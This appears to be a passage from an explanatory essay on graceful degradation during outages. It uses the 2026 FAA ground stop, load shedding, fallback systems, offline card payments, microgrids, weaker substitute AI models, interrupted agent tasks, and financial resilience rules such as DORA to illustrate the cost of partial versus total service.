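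The trouble came from work to modernise the network. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) describes testimony by Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA. On 21 October, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, tried and failed to install new equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician tried again on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was preventing the equipment from being set up properly. Forcing the change through set off what Bedford called "a cascading event on a backup copper line", and signals flooded the network. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) puts the rate at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

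L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two kinds of router, but HPE, which made the new device, says that it worked as configured and isn't a router. Bedford describes a "design flaw" that nobody noticed until three elements combined at the same moment (Burke, 2026, in *L3Harris Technologies*). Engineers had installed 68 similar devices without trouble, but that record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 4%. AVweb, the trade site that Ryan writes for, reported that the FAA had ruled out an AI system called SMART as the cause.

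Stopping departures made sense because planes on the ground, unlike planes in the air, can wait for the system to be repaired. If flights leave at an even rate and each lasts two hours, half of the planes in the air will land within an hour of departures stopping, and the rest within two. The FAA was shedding load by refusing new flights so that controllers could handle the ones already in the air.

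A gentler reduction, such as halting departures only in the affected regions, would have required officials to know which parts of the network they could trust. In *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says old routers had made the network inconsistent, and that the decision was to "shut down the airspace" until engineers had found and fixed the source of the flood. Duffy was also asking Congress for $50 billion to replace old equipment, which gave him a reason to blame it. Some anonymous controllers dispute his account, according to *Ground Stop Could Cost U.S. Airlines Hundreds of Millions of Dollars* (Vasile, 2026).

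The investment research firm Bernstein estimated that the stop would cost the four largest American airlines $345 million before tax, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between about $270 million and $430 million. Vasile writes that smaller airlines could raise the total above $500 million. The stop disrupted travel for about 1.5 million passengers over three days. The number of cancelled flights is less certain. Ryan counts more than 18,500 by Monday morning and Burke nearly 10,000, while The Straits Times reports more than 18,000 flights "disrupted", which may include delays.

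Much of this loss probably came after the stop had ended. If airlines normally ran 25,000 flights a day and 7,000 would have left during the stop (both rough assumptions), even the lower count of cancellations is well above 7,000. Planes and crews were in the wrong places, and some airlines took longer than others to fix this. On Sunday JetBlue cancelled 28% of its flights and American 22%, while Delta, Southwest and United cancelled between 3% and 5%, even though all five had faced the same stop. The FAA could reduce service safely, but how quickly service recovered depended partly on the airlines' schedules and spare crews.

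### Refusing some work and paying for spare capacity

A payment processor can often shed load more selectively than the FAA did. Suppose it can handle only 40% of its usual traffic, and urgent payments make up 30%. If it refuses payments at random, 60% of the urgent ones fail. If it takes urgent payments first, they all succeed, along with one in seven of the others.

The difficulty is deciding which payments count as urgent. Every shop has a reason to label its payments urgent, and if 80% of the traffic carries the label, half of the labelled payments will fail, including half of the truly urgent ones. Refused customers also tend to try again, which can start a retry storm.

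When a hosted AI provider has to refuse some requests, it also matters how the refusals are spread across jobs, because one job can take many requests. An agent, meaning a program in which an AI model carries out a series of steps, might need 20 answers to finish a job. If the provider refuses a tenth of all requests at random, only 12% of such jobs will finish without a refusal. If it instead turned away a tenth of the jobs at the start and served the rest in full, it could finish 90% of all jobs with about the same capacity. To do this, it would have to know which requests belong to the same job.

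The surest way to avoid refusing work is to have enough spare capacity already running, but this is expensive if the aim is full service. A firm with two sites that wants to maintain full service when either one fails has to buy 200% of the capacity it needs. If it will accept 70% of normal service in an emergency, each site needs only 70% of normal capacity, and the total falls to 140%.

The spare machines have to be on before the failure. In London, some customers who waited until the zone had failed couldn't get replacements. Owners can lower the cost by giving spare processors work that can wait, such as a long-range forecast, and stopping it in an emergency. This doesn't work if clearing the processors and loading another model takes longer than the service can be interrupted.

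In *Looking Forward*, reliability engineers Xing and Lin (2025) suggest varying the amount of redundancy instead of keeping it constant. A system of AI agents would run fewer duplicate processes and checks when risk is low or energy is short, and more when risk is high or energy is plentiful. This would save money on an ordinary day. In a blackout, however, risk is high and energy is short, so the rule would call for both more redundancy and less, and someone has to decide beforehand which condition takes priority.

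### Simpler substitutes

A simpler fallback does the same job less well. If the old planner on the delivery firm's own computer produces routes that take 15% longer, a van that normally delivers 100 parcels in a shift will deliver about 87, which is far better than parking it. But the planner still needs the day's orders, and it can't get them during an outage if they are stored in the same cloud as the AI model.

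Fixed rules need even less computing power, but they fail when conditions change or when people learn them. A bank that loses its fraud model might decline every payment over £200. This would stop the largest thefts until criminals learned to keep each payment below the limit. It would also block honest customers, such as someone paying for a car repair.

Cached answers suit questions whose answers rarely change. A bank's chatbot can reuse saved opening hours but not a saved balance. Stock figures fall in between. If a warehouse sells 40 units of a product an hour without restocking, a count saved six hours ago is 240 too high, and a shop that relies on it may sell goods that are out of stock. Showing the age of an answer helps a human reader more than it helps a program, unless engineers have set an age at which the program rejects it.

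Jacob Gabrielson of Amazon argues against such substitutes in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, because a fallback is hard to test, runs only in an emergency and can make the emergency worse. In his example, from about 2001, Amazon's web servers kept shipping times in caches, and if a cache failed, its server queried the main database instead. When the caches all failed at about the same time, the queries locked up the database. That brought down most of the website and halted the warehouses, which used the same database. Gabrielson would rather make the main system more reliable, or use both paths every day so that neither goes untested.

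This is a strong objection to fallbacks that add load to a shared component. It is weaker against a fallback that runs on its own, such as a planner at the depot, where the advice to use both paths is easy to follow. The firm could plan one ordinary day a month with the old software. A company with a backup model could send it 1% of normal traffic. At 10,000 requests a day, that would give the company 100 chances a day to notice that the backup no longer works.

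### Paying without a connection

Chip cards have long been able to step down. When a terminal can't reach the bank, it can check a digital signature on the card to confirm that the card is genuine, and ask for the PIN. The chip keeps a running total of what the customer has spent since the chip last contacted the bank, and declines further payments once that total reaches a limit. The terminal stores the approved payments and sends them when the connection returns.

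With a spending limit of €100, somebody who steals a card and knows the PIN can take at most €100 offline, however many shops they visit. If a supermarket accepts 2,000 offline payments averaging €25, and one in 200 later proves uncollectable, it loses €250 out of €50,000. Refusing all cards would have cost it far more, at least where customers had no other way to pay.

The same limit means that offline approval only works as a fallback for a short time. A household that spends €40 a day on food and medicine would use up €100 in two and a half days. The bank also can't run its fraud model on a payment it hasn't seen. Many banks issue cards that always require online approval, so the method covers only some customers. In Sweden, where few people carry cash, the central bank and payment companies agreed to make offline card payments possible for essentials such as food and medicine by July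 2026.

Cash works without a network, but people need to have it already, because most cash machines stop when the power fails. The Dutch central bank advises households to keep €70 for each adult and €30 for each child. Neither cash nor an offline card helps if the shop has closed, and shop closures were the main reason card payments fell in Spain during the 2025 blackout.

### Grids that can run alone

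A hospital, port or small town with its own generators or batteries can disconnect from a failing grid and supply itself. Engineers call such a system a microgrid. Its controls have to match supply and demand within seconds, as a national grid's do, but with much less spinning machinery to absorb any mismatch. Solar panels alone are usually not enough, because ordinary ones switch off when the grid fails so that they don't electrocute repair crews.

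Shedding load makes a battery last longer. A hospital with a 6 MWh battery can run everything for three hours at its normal load of 2 MW. If it runs only its essential equipment, which needs 0.8 MW, the battery lasts seven and a half hours. The building has to be wired in advance so that staff can switch off the laundry without switching off the operating theatres.

A microgrid can also fail as it separates from the main grid, if its protective devices respond to the disturbance as if it were a fault inside the microgrid and shut it down. The microgrid also supplies only power, so the hospital could still lose its connection to a hosted AI model.

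### Worse answers without an alarm

With most of these methods, people can see that the service has got worse, but a weaker AI model may produce the same number of answers in the same confident style. Suppose a customs broker's hosted model makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 declarations, and its smaller replacement makes 100. A chart of completed declarations would still show full service.

To judge whether the substitute is worth using, the broker has to compare a wrong declaration with a late one. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a delay, 100 mistakes cost as much as delaying all 1,000 declarations. In general, the substitute beats stopping only if

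(error rate) × (cost of an error / cost of a delay) < 1.

A meeting summary easily passes this test, but a drug dose may fail it because an error can do thousands of times as much harm as a delay.

Xing and Lin recommend checkpoints at which software measures how uncertain a model is and passes doubtful results to a person or a fallback. If the broker's smaller model flagged 200 declarations and these contained 70 of the 100 mistakes, clerks who took three minutes over each declaration would need ten hours to check them. The other 30 mistakes would get through. If the 200 flagged declarations count as delayed, the total harm would equal 500 delays, half that of stopping. This depends on the model being less certain when it is wrong, because the checkpoint won't catch mistakes the model is certain about. The clerks can also become a bottleneck, as Waymo's remote staff did.

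*BEST-Route* (Ding et al., 2025) tested a program that estimates how hard each request is, then chooses a model and how many answers to draw from it. The program cut costs by up to 60% while performance fell by less than 1%. But the experiment was about saving money while every model was available, so the program could still send hard requests to the strong model, which it couldn't do if an outage made that model unavailable.

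In a hypothetical service, 70% of requests are easy and 30% are hard. The strong and weak models both get 98% of the easy ones right, but on the hard ones the strong model scores 95% and the weak one 60%. A program that can choose between them gets about 97% right overall. With only the weak model, it gets about 87%, and the extra mistakes are on the hard requests, which may be the ones that matter most. A firm could reduce the harm by letting the weak model answer only easy requests and holding the rest until the strong one returns.

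Switching between two equally strong models can also change how a service behaves. Engineers adjust their instructions to suit one model, and another may format its answers or interpret the instructions differently. A program that expects a delivery time in one format could reject the new model's answer or, less visibly, misread it.

### Tasks left half done

Interrupting an agent does more harm than interrupting a chatbot, because the agent may already have acted. An agent moving a delivery from one haulier to another might book the new lorry and lose its connection before cancelling the old one, so that two lorries turn up.

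An intermittent outage can leave more tasks half-finished than a total one. Imagine a firm whose agents start 600 tasks an hour, each with ten steps and lasting five minutes. A total outage interrupts the 50 or so tasks in progress and prevents new ones from starting. During an intermittent outage, tasks keep starting. If each step has a 1% chance of failing for good, about 8.6% of tasks will stop after completing at least one step, while about 90% will finish. After four hours, the firm would have about 205 half-finished tasks to sort out, compared with about 50 in a total outage. It could reasonably decide to stop its agents until the connection is steady.

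A missing reply is the hardest case to resolve. If an agent orders a payment and receives no reply, either the order or the confirmation got lost. Sending the order again may pay the supplier twice, while doing nothing may leave the supplier unpaid. The usual remedy is to give every order a unique reference and have the bank ignore any reference it has already processed, so that the agent can safely resend the order with the same reference.

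Xing and Lin also propose rollback, in which a system returns to its last safe state or reverses its recent actions. They offer this as a direction for research and report no trials. Rollback is difficult because cancelling a booking also takes a working connection, and an agent can't work out what to undo if it has lost the model that does its reasoning. A simpler program therefore has to keep a local record of each step and how to reverse it. Some steps can't be reversed. A warehouse can't recall a parcel that a customer has already opened, for example. Engineers can limit this problem by putting the irreversible step last, after all the others have succeeded.

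### Whether a fallback is worth its cost

A fallback that handles only some of a service's work can often prevent most of the loss from an outage. A firm that loses £20,000 for every hour its service is down, and expects to be without its model for ten hours a year, would lose £200,000 a year. A fallback that can handle 40% of orders would save £80,000 of that if all orders were equally valuable. If the firm handled its most valuable orders first, and those 40% brought in 70% of the money, it would save £140,000. Extending the fallback to all orders would save at most another £60,000 and would probably cost more than covering the first 40%.

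The fallback also has to work. If it starts properly four times in five, the £140,000 falls to £112,000. A yearly drill that made it fully reliable would be worth up to £28,000. On these figures, graceful degradation is affordable if the firm aims for a tolerable minimum rather than normal service.

The firm does not count losses to others, such as a pharmacy whose delivery doesn't arrive. This omission is the usual argument for regulation.

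### What the rules demand

Finance has the most detailed rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their contracts for digital services and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical or important function. They must test their continuity plans at least once a year, including a switch from the main systems to the backups. Larger firms must also hire testers to attack their live systems at least every three years.

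British regulators require banks to choose an "impact tolerance" for each important service, the most disruption to customers that the bank considers tolerable. Since March 2025, banks have had to show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible conditions. An impact tolerance resembles the hospital's minimum level, but its wording affects which outages are acceptable. For example, a tolerance of two hours without any service would permit the partial outage that lost 4.2 service-hours but not the total stop that lost 3.0.

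Outside finance, the duties are looser. The EU's NIS2 directive requires energy, transport and courier firms above a certain size to plan for continuity, including backups and crisis management, but leaves much of the detail to them. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, including safety components in electricity supply and road traffic, to withstand errors and faults. It mentions backup plans as one way to do this.

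AI providers come under these financial rules mostly through their customers. A hosted model is a digital service, so a European bank that uses one must list the contract in its DORA register. If an important function depends on the model, the bank must also plan for losing it. The rules don't prescribe a drill for a day without AI. Shelby thinks banks' outage planners commonly don't know about the model, and a bank where that is true is unlikely to hold such a drill.

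Direct supervision reaches fewer companies. The EU's first list of critical technology suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain's regime for critical third parties is similar, and the four suppliers it has covered since July 2026 are all cloud companies. They must test their important services against severe disruption, report serious incidents and rehearse their response with customers. The cloud companies also sell access to AI models, including some from other developers. So a bank that uses Claude through AWS has a supplier that regulators supervise, though not necessarily for that service, while a bank that buys the same model directly from Anthropic may not.
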